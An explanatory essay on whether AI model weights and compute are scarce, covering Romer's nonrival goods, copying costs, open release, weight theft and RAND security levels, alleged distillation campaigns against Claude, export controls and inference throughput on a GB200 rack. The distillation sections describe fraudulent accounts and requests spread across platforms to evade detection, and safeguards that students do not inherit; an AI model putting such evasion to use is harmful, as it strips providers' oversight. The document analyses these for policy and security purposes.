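# Are AI Model Weights and Compute Scarce? Copying, Parallel Instances and the Spread of Capabilities

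## What it means for weights and compute to be scarce

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called its weights, and a comparatively short program that determines how a computer combines those numbers with a user's text. Developers keep the weights in a file. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the copy works exactly as well as the original. Running the model requires chips, memory and electricity, together usually called compute, and whatever one user takes of these is unavailable to others. People call both the weights and compute scarce, and sometimes call both abundant, but they don't always mean the same thing by these words.

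### Weights, training and inference

Training produces the weights, which start as numbers that are close to random. The developer feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model predicts each next token. Software measures the error in each prediction and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops and saves the weights.

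Inference is running a trained model. The chips combine the user's tokens with the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again, so a thousand-token answer takes roughly a thousand rounds. The weights stay the same throughout, however many people use them. An instance is one running session with its own text. A weight copy is a duplicate of the weights file, whether or not anyone is running it.

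Engineers measure calculation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" can mean a stock of chips, whose speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), or an amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. A chip that ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a whole day would do about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Since most large owners hold a mixture of chips, analysts convert a stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total peak FLOP/s. The H100 is a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A thousand H100s and 500 chips that are twice as fast make 2,000 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for inference.

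### Rival and excludable goods

The standard explanation of why files and chips behave so differently comes from economic growth theory. Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) classifies goods by whether they are rival and whether they are excludable. A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if one person's use does not limit another's at all. A good is excludable if its owner can prevent others from using it. Romer held that rivalry depends only on technology, while excludability depends on both technology and law. Most rival goods are also excludable, but a space in a shopping-centre car park is an exception because policing it costs more than it is worth. Program code is nonrival, but encryption or a law against copying can make it excludable.

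Romer's main example of a nonrival good is the design for a new product, which he contrasted with a person's ability to add. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. A design can be photocopied. Weights resemble both examples. They hold something like a skill, such as translating or writing code, but the skill isn't tied to a particular body, and the second copy costs far less than the first. A running instance is closer to Romer's person, since it occupies hardware that other work could have used.

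The distinction changes what it takes to double production. In Romer's illustration a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineers' time on a design for a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year in a $10 million factory with 100 workers. To make 200,000 it needs a second factory and another 100 workers. It does not need to design the drive again. Write A for the nonrival design, X for the rival inputs and F(A, X) for output. Then

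F(A, λX) = λF(A, X),

and, if a better design is worth anything,

F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

With 20,000 hours of design work the firm could have had a 30-megabyte drive, so doubling everything, design included, triples the storage it produces.

Because output rises in proportion to the rival inputs, X, paying each of them what it adds to revenue uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the design, A. A firm that sells at marginal cost therefore never recovers the cost of the design. For an AI model, A is the set of weights and X is the chips, buildings and electricity that run them. A developer with twice the hardware can answer twice as many requests from the same weights, but if it sold answers at the cost of running the hardware, it would never recover the cost of training. On Romer's argument, then, a profit-seeking developer needs some way to keep others from using the weights freely.

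### Three meanings of "scarce"

"Scarce" is a looser word than either of Romer's terms. The law professor James Stern observes in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry* (2024) that writers on property tend to treat it as roughly a synonym for "rival". That is too coarse for AI. A thing can be *limited*, meaning that only so many units exist at present and no amount of money will produce another this month. It can be *costly at the margin*, meaning that anyone who pays can have one more unit, but supplying it uses real resources. Or it can be *withheld*, meaning that the owner could share it at almost no cost but chooses not to.

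Each additional unit of compute always costs money, and compute is limited for as long as production lags behind demand. How long that lasts depends on supply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a theoretical paper on automation and the rents that fixed resources earn, warns that if higher rents lead people to build more capacity, the supply was fixed only in the short run, and predictions that assume otherwise fail.

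Weights that already exist are scarce only when someone withholds them. Stern quotes a statement from the legal literature, credited there to the economist Arnold Plant: "intellectual property rights create scarcity whereas property rights in physical goods manage scarcity." Secrecy makes weights scarce in the same way that legal rights make songs and inventions scarce. That scarcity ends when a developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight".

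The first copy of a model's weights is very expensive to produce. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and weights that nobody has trained yet are scarce in the same ways that chips are. But the developer pays that cost to create the weights, and copying them does not incur it again. Price is a poor guide here because it mixes different senses of scarcity. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* states that a markup or a legal monopoly can hold the price above zero even where the resource cost has vanished.

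The table applies these terms to five things that people in the industry buy, protect or compete for. An application programming interface (API) lets customers send text to a model running on the provider's chips and receive the output without receiving the weights.

| | Rival? | Excludable? | Scarce in which sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | No | Yes, until the owner publishes or loses it | Withheld, or not scarce |
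| Chip time for training | Yes | Yes | Limited and costly |
| Chip time for inference | Yes | Yes | Limited and costly |
| Paid access through an API | Yes, as far as each request uses chip time | Yes, through accounts, prices and usage caps | Costly, limited at busy times, sometimes withheld |
| Engineers' know-how | Yes as a person's skill, no once written down | Partly | Limited and slow to produce |

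Chip time for training and chip time for inference have separate rows because they serve different purposes, but they compete because much of the same hardware can do either job. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, an economy divides its computing resources between training larger models and running more instances of existing ones. Know-how is partly scarce, for the reason Romer gave. An engineer who can keep a large training run from failing works for one employer at a time, but the manual she writes can serve everyone who reads it.

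### Is another user nearly free?

Some of the economic literature on AI infers that serving another user is nearly free because the weights are nonrival. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025), which argues for counting "digital labor" as a factor of production, cites Romer on nonrivalry and claims that a developer can deploy a model to one user or a million "with minimal additional cost or degradation". This applies Romer's result about designs to factories, which for AI are the compute that runs the model. The firm in Romer's example could reuse its design but had to build a second factory to double its output.

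*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Yukun Zhang and Tianyang Zhang, 2026) describes a trained model as nonrival but capacity-constrained. Use does not deplete the model, but the provider's chips limit how many requests it can answer. The companion paper, *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026), is less careful, first describing "near-zero marginal cost" and then reintroducing the constraint as a congestion threshold. It scores nonrivalry as q\*/(q\* + Q), where Q is the number of users and q\* is the threshold, so a service with as many users as its threshold scores one half.

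Their empirical scores show the problem with using one number for both the file and the service. Meta's Llama gets 1.00, ChatGPT 0.50 and Alibaba's Qwen only 0.30, although Llama and Qwen are both open-weight. The authors estimate capacity from API rate limits and load from monthly users or downloads. But downloading Qwen's weights doesn't slow down anyone else's copy, so counting downloads as load confuses popularity with congestion.

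*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* makes a more defensible claim, that inference is rival only when serving an additional user consumes capacity or energy. A small model on a customer's own phone may cost its developer nothing further to serve. A large model in a data centre requires computation on somebody's hardware for every token it writes, which is why providers meter by the token. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), a proposal for exchange-traded contracts on tokens, describes training as a one-time fixed cost and inference as a continuing marginal cost, which for a heavily used model comes to far exceed the cost of training. The same paper credits Epoch AI with an estimate that inference took over 60 per cent of major providers' computation by early 2025, but the work it cites dates from 2023, so the figure deserves little weight.

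### A model that loses value when a competitor gets it

The classification is harder to apply to a model whose value depends on nobody else having it. For example, a trading firm might train a model to predict which shares will rise over the next hour, so that it can buy early and sell to later buyers. If a competitor obtains the weights, the firm's own copy still gives the same predictions at the same speed on the same chips. But both firms now place the same orders at the same moment, so the price moves before either has bought much, and the profit shrinks.

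By Romer's definition, the trading firm's weights are still nonrival, because the firm can run them as often as it likes and only what the predictions earn has changed. Stern denies that rivalry is a purely technological attribute. He defines it by the extent to which people's wishes about a resource are incompatible, including the wish that somebody else not use it. A car with four seats is nonrival among friends who are going the same way, but rival when they want to go in opposite directions. Plenty of information, such as cryptographic keys, signature recipes and magic tricks, is valuable because few people have it. Whether a good is rival also depends on how one describes it. Telling someone a secret ends the secrecy but leaves the information unchanged. Similarly, the trading firm's model still works as a predictor but no longer gives the firm an advantage.

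I would be too quick, though, to count Stern as a witness for the trading firm.

Stern sets aside what he calls purely pecuniary preferences, such as when an owner objects to unpaid use only because they want the fee. The trading firm wants the competitor to stop rather than pay a fee. Yet its reason is still money, and the harm reaches it through market prices, a kind of harm that economists usually do not count as a loss to society as a whole. Stern's argument fits better when someone objects to the use itself. He gives the example of the United States trying to keep nuclear weapons technology from spreading, even though several nations can possess the same knowledge at once. A developer that withholds weights for fear of misuse is in a similar position.

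Stern also allows that anyone who dislikes his use of the word can keep calling information nonrival and say that little follows from it. That seems the better course for AI, where it matters so much who is physically using which chips. "Rivalry in use" can then keep Romer's meaning, and "rivalry in value" can describe the trading firm's loss.

Rivalry in value does not require copying. In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, customers care how good a model is relative to the alternatives, so one firm's investment lowers the value of every other firm's existing models. Zhang and Zhang call this the Red Queen Effect. They derive it from assumptions, and their simulation uses only the mechanisms in their equations, so it illustrates the effect without testing it against the market. The strength of the effect must also depend on the job. A hospital that uses a model to read X-rays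 loses little or nothing when a hospital abroad installs the same one. Where others' use does lower a model's value, that loss gives the owner a motive to withhold the weights but does not make them harder to copy.

### Obtaining a model, running it, and running it at scale

Because weights can be copied like any other file but running them requires physical chips, asking who "has access" to a model combines three questions: who can obtain the weights, who can run them, and at what scale.

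Publishing a model's weights makes them available to nearly everyone at once, and stealing them makes them available to the thief. Running the model also requires enough memory to hold the weights, chips fast enough to be useful, and people who can make the system work. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls open weights "inert" without these things. The paper compares them to books in a library that are free to all but listed in a catalogue so large that nobody can find one without hiring a guide. "Inert" is a little strong, because hosting companies run open-weight models, often cheaply, for customers who cannot run them themselves. Tan and colleagues grant this but reply that such hosting depends on terms a company can revoke. These customers can obtain the weights but still need somebody else's permission to use the hardware.

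Paying customers get more than the model. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which studies how investors responded to two Chinese open-weight releases, lists what publishing the weights does not provide: the surrounding software and tools, the capacity to serve users, and contractual assurances. After DeepSeek published R1, use of both open-weight and closed models grew, and demand for compute did not fall. This fits the view that weights are one input among several, although demand was also growing for other reasons.

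Two organisations with identical weights can differ a thousandfold in how many instances they run. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers an extreme case in which training compute levels off at about the amount used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the compute spent on inference grows a hundredfold. A thief who took such a model would avoid the cost of training it, which the paper estimates falls about fourfold each year as algorithms and chips improve, but would still have to pay for all the inference. Running the model at anything like the scale of leading models would cost much more than training it. If training runs keep growing instead, stolen weights would save the thief more, but the thief would still have to pay for inference.

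## How weights are copied, and what keeps others from having them

The size of a weight file is the number of weights, which engineers also call parameters, multiplied by the storage each one takes. Developers usually train with about two bytes per parameter and often round the finished weights to half a byte, at a small cost in accuracy. At half a byte each, the 1 trillion parameters of a large current model take up

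10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB = 4 × 10¹² bits.

A line that carries 1 gigabit (10⁹ bits) per second moves a 500 GB file of weights in about 67 minutes. If the same model were stored at two bytes per parameter, the file would be 2,000 GB and take nearly four and a half hours.

If the transfer costs ten cents a gigabyte, copying the smaller file costs $50. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that chips and staff each accounted for tens of millions of dollars of GPT-4's development cost, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate. Even for a model that cost $100 million to develop, a $50 copy costs one two-millionth as much as the original. Every recipient can also pass the file on. If each holder sends out one copy every 67 minutes, one file becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, which take a little over eleven hours.

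Owners keep outsiders from having a model by refusing to send the file, because the expense of copying it would not stop anyone. Outsiders still get models, or something close to them, in four ways: the owner publishes the weights, the owner licenses a cloud company to host them, somebody steals them, or a competitor trains its own model on the original's answers (distillation).

### Open release and licensed hosting

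A developer that publishes its weights gives away the complete file, but usually not the materials used to make it. Most leading Chinese developers, for example, publish their weights but keep their training data, preprocessing pipelines and training code private, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Publishing weights is irreversible. The developer can take down its download page or attach a stricter licence to the next version, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Google and many other companies conceded this in a July 2026 open letter supporting open release, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which says that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

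Evidence for this route is plentiful because the resulting market is public. Any company with servers may offer a published model to customers. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes how competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing, as Romer's argument predicts.

Licensed hosting transfers much less. The developer places a copy of the weights in a cloud company's data centre under contract, and the cloud's customers use the model as they would through the developer's own API, without receiving the weights. The host gains a product to sell, and its staff may be able to read the weights, depending on the technical arrangement. The developer can end the arrangement and require the host to delete its copy, which works as long as the host complies. However, each host gives outsiders another place to open accounts.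 Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, alleges that Chinese competitors spread their requests across its own API and third-party cloud platforms to avoid detection.

### Theft and the RAND security levels

A thief gets the same file that a download would provide. The owner still has its copy, so it may not notice the theft. Recovering a stolen drive achieves little if the thief has already copied the files. Theft is therefore about as irreversible as publication, although a thief who wants an advantage over others has a reason not to share. The best-known case of weights getting out was a leak in 2023. About a week after Meta began giving its LLaMA weights to approved researchers, somebody posted them for anyone to download.

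Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training and can use the model without the provider's oversight. The lack of oversight matters most to someone who wants to misuse the model. A company that serves a model through an API can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but it has no such control over a copy running on someone else's hardware.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, sets out the standard scale for protection against theft. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank defences by the attacker they should withstand. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, SL1 systems can hold off amateurs, SL3 systems can hold off crime syndicates or disloyal insiders, and SL5 is for a developer that a nation state has made a priority target.

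The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) defines SL5, the top level, as security that "could plausibly thwart" the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions, which is less than a guarantee. It also calls for security that lets developers stay productive. This is difficult because weights are useful only when they are loaded on working machines, and weights that serve millions of users have to be in the memory of many servers at once. According to the FAR.AI talk, some developers also still keep weights on researchers' own computers, though the speaker expects that to become rarer.

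### Distillation

Distillation does not copy the file at all. A developer sends prompts to a stronger model, the teacher, stores the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to produce them. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training reduces

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is ordinary next-token training, except that a model wrote the text. The student keeps its own design and ends up with different weights. It acquires some of the teacher's abilities, mainly those that the prompts exercised.

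A small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, assembled 10,750 training examples and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. According to the report, this method, called distillation, cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

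The teacher's safeguards do not carry over to the student either, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also states that in its own experiments, distillation helped a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects. If that holds generally, a provider cannot contain the danger just by blocking questions on dangerous topics. The provider can close accounts and stop further collection, but it cannot retrieve the stored answers or remove what the student learned from them.

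In 2026, US developers accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale. Anthropic made the most detailed allegations, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and its September report on misuse. Anthropic counts exchanges, each of which is one request and its answer.

| Accused company | Report | Period | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
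| Moonshot AI | February | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The February report attributes more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Between the two reports, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. That period overlaps with the one for the 151 million, so adding the two numbers could count some exchanges twice.

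The three September counts come to about 186 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as their own, so the counts include exchanges that served customers, whether or not anyone later trained on them. An exchange can be a single line or a long piece of programming, so the number of exchanges does not measure how much a student model learned.

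None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Moonshot told Chinese media that the improvements in its Kimi K3 model came from changes to the architecture, not distillation (Lin, *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the US allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

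OpenAI and US government agencies have made accusations similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs, Just Security reports. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, according to MeriTalk's summary. Large-scale collection likely took place, since so many accusers describe similar conduct. The exact numbers and the link to particular companies are harder to judge, because they depend on account records that outsiders cannot examine, and because the accusers are competitors or one side of a trade dispute.

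Sources disagree on how much the collection helped. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Late 2026 offered a rough test, because US companies had made collection harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, and cites one anonymous source who attributed the delay partly to the new safeguards. This suggests some dependence on American outputs, but the evidence is a single source, and ordinary causes may also have contributed to the delay.

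Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Lin quotes, expects the safeguards to affect post-training, the later stage that refines how a model performs particular tasks, and so to slow intermediate releases. Pretraining, which builds the basic abilities, needs large amounts of compute whether or not a developer has a teacher model. On this account, distillation saves a follower some work, but the follower still needs a capable model of its own to train.

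### The dispute over permission

Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic's reports say so and note that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American security agencies' advisory calls it a useful research technique. The open-weight letter places it in a long tradition of learning from existing technology. It asks policymakers to address unlawful extraction from closed models with targeted legal and commercial rules rather than sweeping restrictions on the technique.

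OpenAI and Google signed that letter even though both had complained of Chinese distillation in February. Anthropic does not appear among the signatories. The two positions are still close, because both separate authorised from unauthorised use, but they differ over which error would be worse. A broad ban would catch researchers and small companies that use distillation, a common way to improve models, while a narrow one might miss a competitor that buys answers through intermediaries. American developers use others' outputs too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that the US company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. That only partly supports the Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard, since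 Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid training competing models without permission.

American law does not settle the matter. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, goes through the available claims and finds each one incomplete:

- Copyright requires a human author, so a model's answers do not qualify. The US Supreme Court declined in March 2026 to review the appeals court decision that applied this rule to AI.
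- Trade secret law may protect the weights, but a provider sends the answers to its customers. The closest precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, in which the defendants had scraped 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court reasoned that using a bot to collect more than any person could might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote.
- Contract terms bind the customer who accepted them. They do not bind somebody who later buys the answers from that customer.
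- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access, which is hard to show when the collector holds a valid account.

Tiwari concludes that Congress should write a narrow rule aimed at the method and scale of extraction. Her analysis starts with a competitor that pays for access and respects usage limits. Anthropic alleges campaigns that involved false identities and stolen payment cards, which are unlawful whatever a court decides about distillation. The legal gap matters most for those who buy a model's answers second-hand, since they may not have broken any agreement or deceived anyone.

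The US government has so far relied mainly on warnings and hardware controls. In an April memo, the White House accused groups based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026), and House Republicans proposed a law that would direct the government to identify offenders and consider sanctions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) notes that by mid-October the government had neither blacklisted a Chinese open-weight developer over distillation nor issued a comprehensive policy on it. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licences for some overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The rule limits access to compute, which is a rival input, but doesn't restrict the copying of weights, which are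 nonrival.

A draft rule that China published on 16 October would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk reports that by 20 October no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold and only four had reached the parameter threshold. Technology that is already public is exempt, so developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. GLM-5.5, which has been delayed, could be released too late for the exemption.

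The draft controls treat exporting a model's weights differently from offering access to the model as a service. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that customers abroad could still use Chinese models through APIs, websites and apps. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, although *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a provider using its own overseas infrastructure could qualify for an automatic licence. The commerce ministry also promises automatic licensing for open-source development in a statement reproduced in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* (Global Times). If the ministry keeps that promise, open releases would continue after a registration step. But the government would then have a procedure for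 stopping a particular release before publication, which is the only time when stopping it would work.

### What a copy lacks

Running a model takes chips and also software that divides the model across the chips and schedules users' requests. Good serving software is free for popular open-weight models, but someone who stole a closed model with an unusual design would have to write some of their own. They also wouldn't receive the developer's later corrections or safeguards.

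Someone who copies a model's weights still lacks, above all, the ability to produce the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems, and proposes a separate five-level scale for protecting them. This knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, rather than held in one file as weights can be. That makes it hard to steal completely, but also hard to guard, because some of it fits into a short conversation. A developer could keep its weights secure and still lose its lead if enough of this knowledge reached someone with the compute to use it.

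Moonshot's situation shows that a developer with both weights and know-how still needs computing power. The company owns its models, employs the people who trained them and normally publishes a major release about every six months. According to The Business Times, it expects the gap between major releases to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

A copy is still a good starting point. Its holder can train it further on a modest amount of data, as the Shanghai researchers did with Qwen. The holder can also train other models on its answers, without a provider limiting the number of questions or closing the account.

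### Why a copy loses value

Model weights do not wear out, but better models keep appearing. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capabilities index and found that the top model keeps its place for a median of about seven weeks. Someone who steals the best model and needs two months to get it running will therefore often find that customers can already buy a better one. That better model may well come from the same developer, since the figure tracks models rather than companies.

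Distillers may feel this pressure too. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

A model loses value when it is no longer the best. Customers who need the best results leave. Those who need only adequate results may stay, but once an equally good open-weight model exists, they can use that model through competing hosts for little more than the cost of the computing. Newer models may also do the same job with less computation. A company with a fixed number of chips would then do better to replace its old model, even one it got for free, with a new one it has to pay for.

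How quickly this happens depends on the use. A trading firm's advantage can disappear as soon as a competitor has something better, whereas a company that sorts invoices can keep the same model for years. Misuse is more like the second case, because a stolen or published model that can help someone break into a computer network keeps that ability after better models appear. It becomes less dangerous only as defenders improve. The open-weight letter argues that defenders therefore need models of comparable strength. Whether defenders use them in time depends on how quickly they can fix the weaknesses those models find, and a developer cannot withdraw published weights if defenders turn out to be too slow.

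## What each running instance takes from the hardware

Before anyone can use a model, a provider has to load its weights into memory once for each group of linked chips. Thousands of users can then share that copy, so starting another instance seldom requires loading the weights again unless the chips are full and the provider has to bring more into service. Each new instance takes some memory for its own text and a share of the calculations the chips can do.

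### One loaded copy, many instances

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates these quantities for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters. The model runs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips that have 13.4 TB of fast memory in total. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take up 500 GB, which is more than one chip can hold, so the serving software spreads a single copy over several chips. Each instance with 8,000 tokens of text also needs about 280 MB of its own memory. Ten such instances sharing one copy of the weights therefore need about 503 GB, compared with more than 5,000 GB if each had its own copy.

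Sharing the weights saves time as well as memory. A chip's calculating units can hold only a small part of the weights at once, so the chip must fetch them from memory each time it uses them. If the software groups many requests into a batch, the chip can fetch each weight once and apply it to a token from every request, while keeping the users' texts separate.

Most of Kimi's weights sit in groups called experts. Each layer has 384 of them, and a token passes through only eight, plus one that every token uses, so it needs about 32 billion of the model's trillion parameters. The chips can leave many experts unread when a batch is small, but in a batch of 100 or more requests the tokens together use almost every expert, and the chips have to fetch nearly all the weights.

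Speed also depends on the links between chips. *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, compares two ways of connecting Nvidia chips of the same generation. If the software spreads the model's experts over 16 chips instead of four, each chip fetches 24 per layer instead of 96, and each fetch serves more users. But the chips must then exchange data about 120 times every time the model runs. Fast links connect 72 chips in a GB200 rack and eight in a B200 server. SemiAnalysis measured up to 12,587 tokens per second per chip on the rack and 4,021 on the B200s, although the serving software also differed. A count of H100-equivalents would not reflect most of that gap, because the two chips have similar peak speeds.

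### Prefill and decode

An instance does its work in two stages, which strain different parts of the hardware.

The first stage, prefill, processes the user's input. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, its key and its value. In an operation called attention, the model compares each later token with the earlier keys to determine how relevant each earlier token is, then combines the earlier values in proportion to that relevance. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. The 280 MB that an 8,000-token instance needs is its KV cache, at about 35 kilobytes per token.

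The second stage, decode, writes the answer. The chips fetch the weights and the instance's whole KV cache, compute one new token, add its key and value to the cache, and start again. They can't start on the tenth token until they have the ninth.

In prefill, all the input tokens are already known, so the chips can work on them in parallel, and one fetch of the weights serves 8,000 tokens per request. In decode, one fetch serves a single token per request. For a batch of 100 such requests, Epoch AI's formulas give about 100 milliseconds of calculation and 1 millisecond of moving data in prefill, compared with about 0.05 milliseconds of calculation and 0.92 milliseconds of moving data in each round of decode. Calculation speed therefore limits prefill, and memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory can deliver data, mostly limits decode. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a report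 on SemiAnalysis's tests with coding agents, describes the same division.

### A rack serving Kimi K2.6

Epoch AI's model starts from a simplification. Chips can calculate with one layer's weights while they fetch the next layer's, so the slower of the two activities sets the time:

t = max(t_calculation, t_movement).

Suppose that every request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Each parameter in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 64 billion FLOP per token and about 5 × 10¹⁴ for the whole input. At this precision, the rack's peak speed is 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the input takes 0.7 milliseconds, or about 1 millisecond with attention included. Decode adds roughly half a millisecond over the 1,000 output tokens. It takes this long for so few tokens because Kimi stores its keys and values in compressed form and calculates with them in that form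 during decode, which at least triples the computation for attention but greatly reduces the data to fetch.

Fetching 500 GB of weights takes 0.87 milliseconds at the rack's bandwidth of 576 TB per second. Decode does this 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds whether the batch contains 100 requests or 1,000. Fetching the KV caches adds about half a millisecond per request over the whole answer.

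While decode waits for data, the calculating units are mostly idle. Serving software fills the gap by starting on the input of the next requests, a technique called chunked prefill. With B requests in the batch, the totals are approximately

t_calculation = 1.5B ms,

t_movement = 869 + 0.5B ms.

These are equal when B is about 870. The table shows the formulas' results for values of B above and below that. It assumes perfectly efficient hardware, so the pattern is more reliable than the speeds.

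| Requests in the batch | Calculation | Moving data | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 ms | 919 ms | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | 1,305 ms | 1,304 ms | 770 | 670,000 |
| 1,740 | 2,610 ms | 1,739 ms | 380 | 670,000 |

As the load rises from 100 requests to 870, total output rises sixfold and each user loses only about 30 per cent in speed. Adding an instance in that range takes little extra hardware time, because the chips have to fetch the weights anyway. Beyond 870, the calculating units are fully occupied, and each additional instance takes as much output from the others as it adds. An instance is therefore only weakly rival on a lightly loaded rack but completely rival on a full one. Whether serving another user costs almost nothing depends on the load, which can vary with the time of day.

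The figure of 870 does not cap the number of users. A provider can accept many more if they tolerate slower answers.

With longer texts, total output levels off at far fewer requests. At 25,000 tokens of input, it stops rising at about 130 requests, less than a sixth of the number for inputs a third as long. Beyond that point, requests compete fully with one another. The limit falls so sharply because every token has to attend to all the tokens before it, so the attention work for a whole input grows roughly with the square of its length, while the KV cache grows only in proportion.

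Speculative decoding also increases output by having a small draft model predict several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in one round. Each correct prediction saves a fetch of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but doesn't speed up prefill, so total output rises by a factor of 1.6 to 2. It also uses more calculation per fetch, so the calculating units reach capacity with fewer requests in the batch.

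### From theory to measured speed

Real chips rarely reach their advertised speeds, and the formulas leave out the time chips spend communicating with each other. Epoch AI therefore fitted its model to 111 test runs from InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public collection of inference benchmarks. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture as K2.6. In the best fit, chips achieve 65 per cent of their peak calculation speed and 30 per cent of their peak bandwidth, with an extra 5-millisecond delay in each round. The low bandwidth figure also accounts for the communication between chips.

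This correction lowers the estimated output of a GB200 rack with 8,000-token inputs from slightly over 600,000 tokens per second to about 400,000. Epoch AI takes 35 tokens per second as the slowest speed that users find acceptable, which is close to what several commercial services deliver. Dividing the rack's output by that speed gives about 11,400 simultaneous requests. Their KV caches would fill 3.2 TB of the rack's 13.4 TB of memory, so throughput would limit the number of requests well before memory did.

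The 400,000 figure is still an extrapolation. Before the correction, the model overestimated the test results fivefold on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but the highest-throughput tests ran on systems much smaller than a full rack.

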